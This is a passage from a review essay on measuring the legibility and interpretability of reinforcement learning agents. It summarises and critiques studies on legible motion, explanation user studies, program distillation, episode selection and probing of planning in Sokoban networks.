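$$P(G)\,\exp\big(V_G(S)-V_G(Q)\big)$$

The exponent is the progress the robot has made towards G. If a movement brings the robot 2 units closer to A and 0.9 units closer to B, A becomes about three times as likely as B (e^1.1 ≈ 3), which gives A the same probability as before, 0.75.

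The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the formula does not penalise even a very long detour. Dragan and Srinivasa show that in a simple case with two goals, a program that maximises legibility will exaggerate the arc without limit. They prevent this by capping the cost of the path.

### Building legibility into a policy

Many reinforcement learning agents collect rewards indefinitely and have no final destination, unlike a robot arm reaching for a particular place. Researchers therefore ask how easily an observer could tell which of several reward functions or policies an agent is following.

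A policy-legible Markov decision process does this by changing the reward. The designer first works out the best policy for each of N possible reward functions. The agent then trains on a new reward, the observer's belief in its true reward function n. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=\frac{w_n}{w_1+\dots+w_N},\qquad w_m=e^{\beta Q_m(s,a)}$$

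Here Qₘ is the action's expected return under the best policy for reward function m, and β sets how strongly differences in return affect the belief. This observer judges each step on its own, so in the two-goal example the second informative step would earn 0.75 again, not 0.9. This simplification keeps training almost the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues object that the best policies for all the goals are hard to obtain when several agents learn at once and keep changing. Their own method rewards an action for moving the observer's belief closer to the true goal. They illustrate the potential benefit with two agents that must meet at one of several exits, where only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell which of two exits it is heading for during the first five steps, and the pair needs 18 moves in total.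 If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the total falls to 16.

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, leave training alone and adjust the action values of a finished policy π:

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\alpha\log P(\pi\mid s,a)$$

The last term penalises actions that would make an observer believe the agent is following another policy, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one action has a value of 10 and leaves the observer's belief in the agent's actual policy at 0.5, while another has a value of 9.8 and raises that belief to 0.75. With α = 1 the adjusted values are 9.31 and 9.51, so the agent picks the more legible action. With α = 0.1 they are 9.93 and 9.77, so it picks the more rewarding one.

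To measure the gain and the loss that comes with it, Persiani and Hellström trained an agent to travel through a tunnel, collect reward on cells of its own colour and avoid obstacles. Each tunnel also contained cells of three other colours, which agents with other policies would seek.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's average belief in the true policy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
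| Share of available reward collected, own colour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Share of available reward collected, other colours | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Tunnels completed without a crash | 99% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |

With four policies to choose from, a belief of 0.25 would be no better than a guess. The agent became easier to identify mainly because it stayed away from the other colours, and it lost little reward. Persiani and Hellström conclude that performance suffers noticeably only at high values of α. The reward results support this conclusion better than the crash rate does, since crashes rose from 1% of tunnels to 5% at the smallest adjustment and to 13% at the largest. Most of the gain in legibility came by α = 1, and higher values mainly added crashes.

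A more practical measure is whether a teammate finishes a job sooner. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) paired a leader that knew the order of the targets with a follower that had to infer each one from the leader's movements. In one task, the two had to stand together to pick up each of six food items. A policy-legible leader reduced the total steps on five of the seven grid sizes, even counting its own detours. On the three largest grids, the follower identified each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner. The paper describes the follower's improvement as significant at every size, but its p-value for the smallest grid is 0.08.

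In the other task, two hunters had to surround seven fleeing prey one after another. The legible leader cut the average time from 113 steps to 90 on a 10×10 grid but made no difference on larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that on large grids a leader that heads straight for its target leaves the prey less opportunity to cluster, which offsets the benefit of clearer signals. The prey kept their distance but did not try to infer the hunters' intentions, and legibility could be a further disadvantage against opponents that do.

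### Whose model of the observer?

In the tunnel experiment, the observer was a copy of the agent's own network. The agent adjusted its behaviour to suit that observer, which also supplied the legibility score. The experiment had no human participants. Faria and colleagues' follower was also a program that used Bayesian inference to work out the leader's target. These results show that the methods work when the observer reasons roughly as the designer assumed.

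Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, turn the copied observer into a general design. They describe the agent as a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables such as beliefs, goals and actions depend on each other. The observer has a network with the same structure but possibly different probabilities. Comparing the goals in the two networks measures legibility, and comparing the plans measures predictability. The legibility figures come from the tunnel experiment. The paper also introduces a feature that highlights parts of the agent's view as an explanation, but supports it only with illustrations.

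*The Mirror Agent Model* describes one test with people, which used speech instead of movement. A robot announced steps of its plan, and participants guessed its goal. They guessed correctly much sooner when the robot began with the steps that the observer model rated most informative than when it announced the steps in forward or reverse order.

A mirrored observer is convenient because the agent doesn't need a separate model of how people think. But a person watching a tunnel agent doesn't have its action values and may not know which colours are possible goals. Persiani and Hellström (2021) themselves argue in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* that a robot should make its plans legible within the observer's picture of the robot, which may be wrong. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) relaxes another common assumption, that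 the observer sees every move. In one of its grid worlds, the best legible policy depended on how likely the observer was to see the agent's actions.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their model by recruiting 432 people online to watch a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the path that the model rated more legible averaged 6.75 and the more predictable path 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two paths was statistically significant but explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

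Other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The model's predictions held for the dot and seemed to hold for the human, although the p-value printed for the human comparison is 0.28, probably a misprint for 0.028. They failed for HERB, whose arc matched people's expectations at least as well as its straight reach. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, they got five different answers, which no single cost function could have matched. One person thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

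Another experiment tested the cap on exaggeration, with 297 people and seven versions of the dot's path. Legibility improved from the most direct path up to the one capped at 40, but not beyond that, although the formula's score kept rising. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version, capped at 320, were less sure of the goal than those who saw the version capped at 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. The model can't represent that possibility, because it divides all of the observer's belief among the listed goals.

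### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

If an agent's behaviour isn't clear by itself, an explanation might help. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could work out an agent's goal with the help of four explanation methods. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

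- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is vulnerable.
- Survive: half a point for every time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive.

The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each explanation method, giving 400 answers per method. A video showed what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. A reward forecast gave the agent's predicted rewards over the next 40 time steps, as a chart and in words. An action description stated the agent's next move in a sentence. A saliency map highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced that move.

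After each set of four questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were, how easy it was to identify the goal and how well they understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
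| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with between 5 and 9 for the other methods and about 5 expected from guessing. Nearly half of the answers given with the video were still wrong, though guessing would get only 25% right. Accuracy ranged from 69% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 41% for the one that ate dots, which people often mistook for the first agent.

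With the reward forecast, people identified agents' goals more often than chance overall, mainly because only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative forecast rewards. They identified that goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three.

With the action description, people correctly identified the goal of the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers across all four agents, and someone who ignored the explanation and picked "survive" that often would still be right about that agent 36% of the time. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the highlighted objects mattered to the agent for the same reasons they would matter to a human player.

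### High ratings for explanations that didn't help

People were often confident in wrong answers. With the action description, they were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, and 28% of those were correct. With the saliency map, they were this confident in 47%, and 24% of those were correct. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only with the video, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Towers and colleagues also report that accuracy with the action description fell as confidence rose. That trend is weak, because it depends on nine answers at the lowest level of confidence and 48 at the highest. Accuracy barely changed across the levels in between.

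People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding of the video and the action description almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward forecast had the lowest ratings on all three questions but the second-highest accuracy, so a researcher who collected only ratings would have recommended the action description over it.

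Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers add that the studies that do involve people commonly ask for their opinions. They call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting an agent's behaviour or completing a task with it. They would still collect ratings to find out whether people want to use a method and to detect misplaced confidence like that in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Two earlier experiments also found high confidence and poor accuracy when people were asked to choose the better of two agents or name the rewards an agent valued most.

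### What the Ms. Pac-Man study can and can't show

The design's main strength is that every question has a known answer, so very different kinds of explanation can be compared on the same task. It also tests whether people understand an agent's long-term goals, which next-action prediction largely misses. But the known answer is the reward used in training, and an agent may not have learned to pursue that reward well. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, so some answers marked wrong may have reasonably described what the agent was doing.

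The study had no group that saw the game without an explanation, although Gyevnar and Towers recommend one. They suggest using a sentence that states the next action as a baseline, which is close to no explanation but could still mislead people. The comparison also can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its format. The most successful method was a video of the agent playing, so people may have found it easier to judge behaviour than to interpret numbers or highlighted pixels. A group that watched ordinary clips of each agent would have tested this.

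Choosing from four goals is also easier than finding an unknown one. A developer investigating a faulty agent has no such list, and the real goal may be one that nobody would have put on it. But developers know more about reinforcement learning than most of the participants, and they can spend longer than the 14 minutes the whole survey typically took. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after its opening questions about the instructions.

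Towers may also have a conflict of interest, having helped to develop three of the four methods, including the video and the reward forecast. The only method from another group did worst. Others can check the comparison using the published agents, code and answers, but one game and four goals are too few to rank explanation methods in general.

### Letting people ask for the evidence

A fixed explanation may not cover what the user wants to find out. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search a library of video clips of an agent driving on a motorway. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, they can ask for clips where the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program translates the request into a logical formula and finds the clips that satisfy it.

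The first experiment tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. The analysis included 38 of the 40 participants. On four of six multiple-choice questions, about 90% chose the correct query, clip or description, compared with 25% expected by chance. This shows that most people understood the queries, but not that the clips helped them understand the agent.

The second experiment addressed that with a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy of trying to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the trigger. Eight used queries, and five watched a fixed series of clips that an established program, HIGHLIGHTS, had selected as important. An exact answer scored 3 points, an exact answer among several guesses scored 2, and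 a partly correct answer scored 1, but the final answer had to be a single guess.

| | Average score after two example clips | Average final score | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.00 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| Fixed clips | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1 of 5 |

The final scores for queries and fixed clips differ by only 0.48 points, which could easily be chance with groups this small. Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for queries. The change in scores does favour queries, but the group with fixed clips started a full point higher, so it had less room to improve and more room to decline.

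The recordings of how people worked are more informative. Six of the eight people who could query for clips revised their first hypothesis, and four of those six improved their score. They could ask for clips that would prove them wrong, for instance by removing the lane from the query to see if the car still lost control. Three of the five people with fixed clips identified the right trigger but then gave it up for a vaguer one. One of them said that even a hundred more clips wouldn't help, because she needed to refute her hypothesis and couldn't choose clips that would do so.

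The query system can find only behaviour that is already in the library, and users can describe that behaviour only in terms that the designer has put in the menus. Participants in the first experiment wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars, which the menus didn't allow. The fault was also a simple rule that the menus could express exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well queries would uncover a goal or a plan that the designer hadn't anticipated. Each session took about 45 minutes with a researcher present, and the effort such studies require is one reason for the interest in measures of interpretability that need no participants.

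## Can interpretability be measured without human subjects?

User studies take time, need a varied group of participants, raise ethical questions and are hard to repeat. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that testers with different levels of skill can lead researchers to different conclusions. They add that people tend to favour simple explanations, so a study that relies heavily on human judgement may reward persuasiveness. An automatic score takes little effort per policy and other researchers can check it, but it is difficult to show that the score is related to a person's understanding.

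### Size and running time as substitutes for a reader

Simulatability is how well and how easily a person can work out a policy's action in a given state. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) adopts Zachary Lipton's distinction between the effort of working out one action and the effort of reading the whole policy. In a balanced decision tree with 128 leaves, reading the whole policy means reading 127 yes-or-no questions, but working out one action means answering only seven.

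Kohler and colleagues estimate the first kind of effort by the time a computer needs to choose an action, and the second by the size of the policy in bytes. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a neural network that already performs a task well.
2. Train a simpler policy to imitate it, a process called distillation. In the version that worked best on the simulated robots, the simpler policy plays, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state reached, and training repeats on the growing set of examples. The simpler policy therefore also learns what to do after its own mistakes.
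3. Rewrite the simpler policy as plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out. The paper calls this unfolding.
4. Run every program on the same type of processor, and record its size and its time per action.

Without unfolding, small and large policies of the same type had almost the same running time, because software libraries carry out many operations at once.

One unfolded policy plays MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb a hill. From the car's position x and velocity v, the program computes three scores and picks the action with the highest:

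$$\begin{aligned}\text{push left:}&\quad 0.969x-30.830v+0.575\\ \text{don't push:}&\quad -0.205x+22.592v-0.630\\ \text{push right:}&\quad -0.763x+8.237v+0.054\end{aligned}$$

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, when the car is moving right, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. At v = −0.02 they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A person can find the action with six multiplications. But neither size nor running time measures how hard it is to see that the car gains speed by pushing roughly in the direction it is already moving.

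### What 40,000 small policies showed

Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks. The policies were linear formulas like the one above, ordinary decision trees, decision trees that combine several features in each test, and small neural networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

No single type of policy offered the best trade-off between return and interpretability on every task. A small neural network did best on LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, and a tree did best on Pong. On LunarLander, return fell only when the policy became very simple. But none of the simple policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, in which 180 numbers describe each state, compared with 20 in Pong.

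The measures partly agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models based on equations. Trees score better than neural networks on running time, but a neural network can score better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues see this difference as evidence that the two measures capture Lipton's distinction. The difference also makes agreement with user studies easier to find, because if two measures rank trees and networks in opposite orders, one of them will match almost any study.

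The comparison also relies on published conclusions about types of model, mostly from work on classification. Nobody read the new programs and tried to predict their actions. The paper justifies unfolding partly by arguing that the measurements would otherwise contradict the user studies, so the agreement between the measurements and the studies is not fully independent evidence.

### Does the simple version behave like the original?

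A readable copy of a neural network explains it only if the two behave alike. The usual check is fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, show that fidelity can be misleading by copying a LunarLander agent in two ways. A decision tree matched the agent's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression, which computes a score for each action, matched in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the agent's return.

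The share of actions on which a copy matches the original agent does not determine the copy's return, because a disagreement high above the ground may have no effect, while one just before landing can cause a crash. Return does not measure faithfulness either, since a copy whose return is almost twice the original's is clearly behaving differently. Fidelity can also be perfect for trivial reasons. One of the agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action at every step, which any copy could match.

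Qian and colleagues also gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its actions. But the tree's inputs came from a neural network and have no known meaning. One of its rules is to take action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. A person can apply this rule just by comparing numbers, so a correct answer doesn't show that they understand why Ms. Pac-Man turned. The printed trees are only three levels deep, for readability, while the fidelity and return figures come from the full trees.

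Other explanations leave the network as it is and rate how much each feature of the state influenced an action. XRL-Bench scores such explanations in three ways:

- Hide or alter the features rated important. If the explanation is faithful, the agent's choice should change.
- Hide or alter the features rated unimportant. The choice should stay much the same.
- Change the state very slightly. A stable explanation should barely change.

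Suppose an explanation rates a lander's falling speed as the main reason for firing its engine. If the explanation is right, setting that speed to zero should often change the action. But the agent then sees a lander that is hovering, not one whose speed is unknown. Qian and colleagues warn that hiding features can also create states unlike any the agent meets in practice, where its reaction may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

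Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help people. For example, participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study seem to have misread the saliency maps, and none of these scores would detect such a mistake.

### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) was an early attempt to replace human readers with GPT-4. It tested policies already written as programs. One copy of GPT-4 explained a program in plain language, without programming terms or line-by-line instructions. A second copy checked the explanation for jargon. A third saw only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tried to rebuild the program five times. The score, called LINT, is the similarity in behaviour between the original program and the best of the five attempts.

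In a first test, the method rebuilt all ten ordinary programs, including one that computes factorials and one that sorts a list, but none of the versions that had won a contest for unreadable code. The main test used 20 computer-generated policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Bashir and colleagues made the policies harder to read by adding lines that did not change how they played.

| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same result against an opponent |
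|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| A different policy from the same 20, chosen at random | 0.733 | 0.615 |

The scores fell as expected, but readers need the last row to interpret them. Any two of these policies choose the same action in about 73% of states, so an explanation that scores 0.73 conveys almost nothing specific about the program.

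Bashir and colleagues assumed that the padded programs were harder for people to understand, and they still regard user studies as the best test. They warn that the language model may have more or less knowledge than the intended reader. They also advise against training policies to achieve a high LINT score, because the explanations might then start to contain the code in a disguised form.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can rebuild a program from its behaviour, without an explanation. It uses 75 hidden programs across five games. The language model watches a hidden program play, can write opponents to test its reactions, and then submits a program to imitate it. The score measures how much closer the submission's actions are to the hidden program's than those of a simple starting program. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of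 the gap.

This score depends heavily on the reader. GPT-5.5's average distance from the same hidden programs fell from 0.15 to 0.08 with better tools and more reasoning effort. To measure interpretability, the score would at least have to rank the programs in a similar order whichever model did the reading. The average rank correlation between models was 0.61 in poker but only 0.09 in RoboCode, a tank-fighting game. Part of the disagreement is noise, because most models tried each program only once.

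Rahmani and colleagues also tested replacing the records of play with a written summary. The average distance rose from 0.15 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.23 to 0.35 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In the strategy game Halite, however, all four models tested did better with the summary. A good summary can therefore be more useful than the records themselves, but it often loses details that the reader needs.

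Very different programs can act almost identically, so a rebuilt program that matches the original's behaviour may not match its reasoning. Still, models that had a rebuilt program while designing an opponent for the hidden program won more often than models that had only the rules of the game, though less often than models that had the real code.

### Choosing which episodes to show

A person can watch only a few episodes of an agent's behaviour, so the choice of episodes matters. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a method called REACT. REACT begins with ten random starting positions and records what the agent does from each. It then repeatedly alters and combines the positions and keeps the ten with the highest scores. This resembles the search that found weaknesses in the football agent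 TiZero, but REACT searches for variety instead of failures.

The score of a trajectory τ depends on three quantities:

- Local diversity, D_l, is the number of different positions the agent visits, divided by the number of positions available.
- Global diversity, D_g, is the distance from τ to the most similar of the other trajectories, divided by the greatest distance possible between two positions. The distance between two trajectories is the average distance from each position in one to the nearest position in the other.
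- Certainty, C, is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took.

REACT combines them as

$$F(\tau)=D_g(\tau)+\min_{t}\sqrt{\big(D_l(\tau)-D_l(t)\big)^2+\big(C(\tau)-C(t)\big)^2}$$

where t ranges over the other trajectories. An uncertain trajectory gets no credit for uncertainty as such, only for being more or less certain than the others.

Suppose the set contains two straight paths of five squares each, side by side and three rows apart on a 9 × 9 grid. Opposite corners of the grid are 11.3 squares apart, so global diversity is 3/11.3 = 0.27. Each path has a local diversity of 5/81. If the average certainty is 0.9 on one path and 0.6 on the other, the second term is 0.30 and the total is 0.57. Like a comparison of occupancy measures, this distance ignores the order in which the agent visits the squares.

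Altmann and colleagues evaluate the chosen episodes with a score that they also call fidelity. It measures how far the episodes' returns lie from their average, giving longer episodes more weight, and does not involve matching actions. They compared REACT with random starting positions and with a search that used this score directly. The figures are approximate.

| Agent | Random positions | Direct search | REACT |
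|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Grid with holes | 1.5 | below 0.3 | above 2 |
| Robot arm, early in training | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Robot arm, halfway | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm, fully trained | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT did best with agents that were still unreliable. However, global diversity alone did at least as well as the full formula on the open grid and with the arm early in training. The direct search scored lower than random positions on both grids, even though it was designed to raise the score in the table. This suggests a problem with how the search used the score, so outperforming it on the grids is weak evidence for REACT.

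The score can be low even when the episodes represent an agent accurately. The fully trained arm reached its target from almost anywhere, so its returns hardly varied, and ten episodes that showed this consistency would score close to zero. Altmann and colleagues note that REACT's episodes still covered more of the space around the arm, which could help a viewer judge how it copes with unusual positions. They did not test this with viewers, but the earlier study of counterfactual trajectories, which also showed an agent in unusual situations, offers some indirect support.

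### Reading a plan from the network

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the network. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without being given a model of how moves change the board. Its network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

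Bush and colleagues first tested whether those numbers contain information about the agent's future moves:

1. They chose two concepts that a plan might use. For each square, one is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can be "never".
2. They let the agent play 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards, according to what it had actually done.
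3. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict each label from the 32 numbers for that square. A probe has only 160 parameters, so it can hardly work out a plan itself.
4. They tested the probes on 1,000 new episodes and compared them with probes that saw only the board.

The probes that read the network did far better than those that read the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. Forcing the agent to wait five steps before its first move made the predictions more accurate, as one would expect if it used the time to improve its plan.

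### Changing the plan to see whether behaviour follows

A probe can decode information that the network never uses. To find out whether an agent uses a decoded concept, researchers have to change how the network represents that concept and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The study of KataGo's activations left this step for later work.

A probe learns a set of 32 weights for each label. Adding the weights for "left" to the network's numbers at a square pushes the network towards representing "left" there. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with a choice of route for the agent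 and 200 with a choice of route for a box, and repeated the tests with random edits of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edits | Box's route | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses these representations to choose a route. The comparison with random edits is essential, because disturbing the network at random was sometimes enough to send the agent the long way round. The random edits also varied widely in how often they worked.

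Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a much weaker link between decoding and use. They trained a similar network and made edits in difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. The accuracy in the table is the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
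|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Only editing the box directions had a strong effect. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but editing either rarely changed what the agent did, possibly because the network plans mainly in terms of boxes. The agent's path largely follows from its planned pushes, so a probe could infer the path from the box plan, and editing the path would leave that plan intact.

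The 7.1% for the agent's direction and the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved come from very different tests. Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeated the edits as the agent moved, and used levels with an obvious alternative route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in levels where a change of direction might make no sense. They suggest that the unedited squares still held contradictory information, and the agent usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores a concept. For box directions, the success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked, because the agent tended to resist pushes that would trap a box.

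### What the internal plan explains

The internal plan can explain behaviour that looks pointless from outside. The Sokoban agent studied by Taufeeque and colleagues sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When it starts to circle, its plan is often less accurate than usual, and the plan improves faster while it circles. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to circle to gain time to plan, but someone watching a video might mistake the circling for a fault.

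How the agent arrives at its plan is less certain. Bush and colleagues describe a process that resembles a search from both ends, and they think the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares several plans by their expected value, though they have little confidence in this negative result. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the network's weights, not only probes, to work out part of the mechanism. Particular channels store future pushes, and the connections between them extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target. At an obstacle, negative values travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. This supports Bush and colleagues' description of a search from both ends and explains how the agent can drop a bad plan without comparing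 complete alternatives.

### Would a person understand the strategy?

The Sokoban arrows come closest to showing a strategy, because a person can read them as a plan and the edits show that the agent uses at least part of it. But the method relied on researchers guessing suitable concepts in advance. Sokoban makes this unusually easy, since each square of the board has its own place in the network. In a less orderly environment, an agent might plan in terms that nobody thought to test. Even a correctly decoded plan may be too long or too detailed for a person to follow.

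The scores for programs and selected episodes are easier to apply to new tasks, but they measure understanding less directly. A short program can be hard to explain even if it is easy to execute, as the MountainCar formula shows. A varied set of episodes can cover every part of a grid and still leave the viewer unsure what the agent is trying to reach.

Researchers could check an interpretability score directly by taking policies with very different scores and asking people to identify each policy's goal, as in the Ms. Pac-Man study. If the score ranked the policies in roughly the same order as people's accuracy did, researchers could use it for routine comparisons and reserve user studies for important decisions. The Overcooked test partners were compared with people in a similar way. For interpretability scores, the closest equivalent here is Kohler and colleagues' comparison with earlier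 user studies, but it concerns types of model rather than how well people understand particular policies.

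## What would an evaluation covering all three properties involve and cost?

Researchers have mostly measured diversity, exploitability and interpretability in separate studies, with different agents and games. A few evaluations report several properties of the same agent. None of those below covers all three, but they show what several scores can reveal that return doesn't, and where they can mislead.

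### Several scores for one agent

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) proposed many small tests, each aimed at one ability, such as memory or exploration. In the memory test, an agent sees a signal at the first step of an N-step episode and has to repeat it at the last. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to N = 30 and no better than chance beyond that. A summary score would show only that the agent had some memory. Plotting performance against N also helped identify the cause of the failure, because the developers had trained the network on sequences of 30 steps.

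A chart shows an agent's scores for seven abilities side by side. At 2019 prices, running the full set of tests on one standard algorithm cost less than $6. But the tests measure how well an algorithm learns single-agent tasks, so they can't show whether an opponent could exploit the resulting policy or whether anyone could interpret it.

*Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026), a University of Sheffield thesis, compares how agents trained with SAC, TD3 and DDPG (from which TD3 derives) move a simulated seven-jointed robot arm to a target. TD3 had the highest average return over six training runs, but its arm and DDPG's often quivered, while SAC's moved smoothly. The reward was 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else, so it did not penalise quivering. Nkhumise noticed the difference by watching the arm, and the thesis has no numerical measure of it.

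The algorithms also differed in how much tuning they needed. Nkhumise tuned each one separately for five episode lengths, then measured how much it lost when a single setting was used for all five. On a scale from 0 to 1, TD3 lost 0.030, DDPG 0.003 and SAC 0.002. TD3's loss was 15 times SAC's but still small. Varying the episode length instead of adding harder tasks, such as pushing objects, cut the resources needed for the test by a factor of about 15, but the test doesn't show how much tuning the algorithms would need across different tasks.

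The summaries in the thesis are less convincing than the separate measurements. In one of TD3's six runs, performance collapsed and then recovered. The reliability rankings did not reflect this because they were based on median results, and TD3 even ranked as the least likely to suffer a long-term drop. SAC came first on three of the five reliability measures and last on two, while TD3 came first on two, second on two and last on one. Nkhumise ranks SAC first for reliability overall, but the two algorithms have the same average rank, 1.8.

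SAC beat TD3 on five of six summary measures and DDPG on all six. Neither result was statistically significant at the chosen level of 0.01. With only six measures, no result could have been, because even winning all six has a probability of 1/64, or 0.016, if each comparison is a coin toss.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied 12 measures of reliability to agents built on 15 language models. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. The researchers deliberately left out adversaries, so their robustness scores don't measure exploitability.

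### What it costs to rank algorithms by return alone

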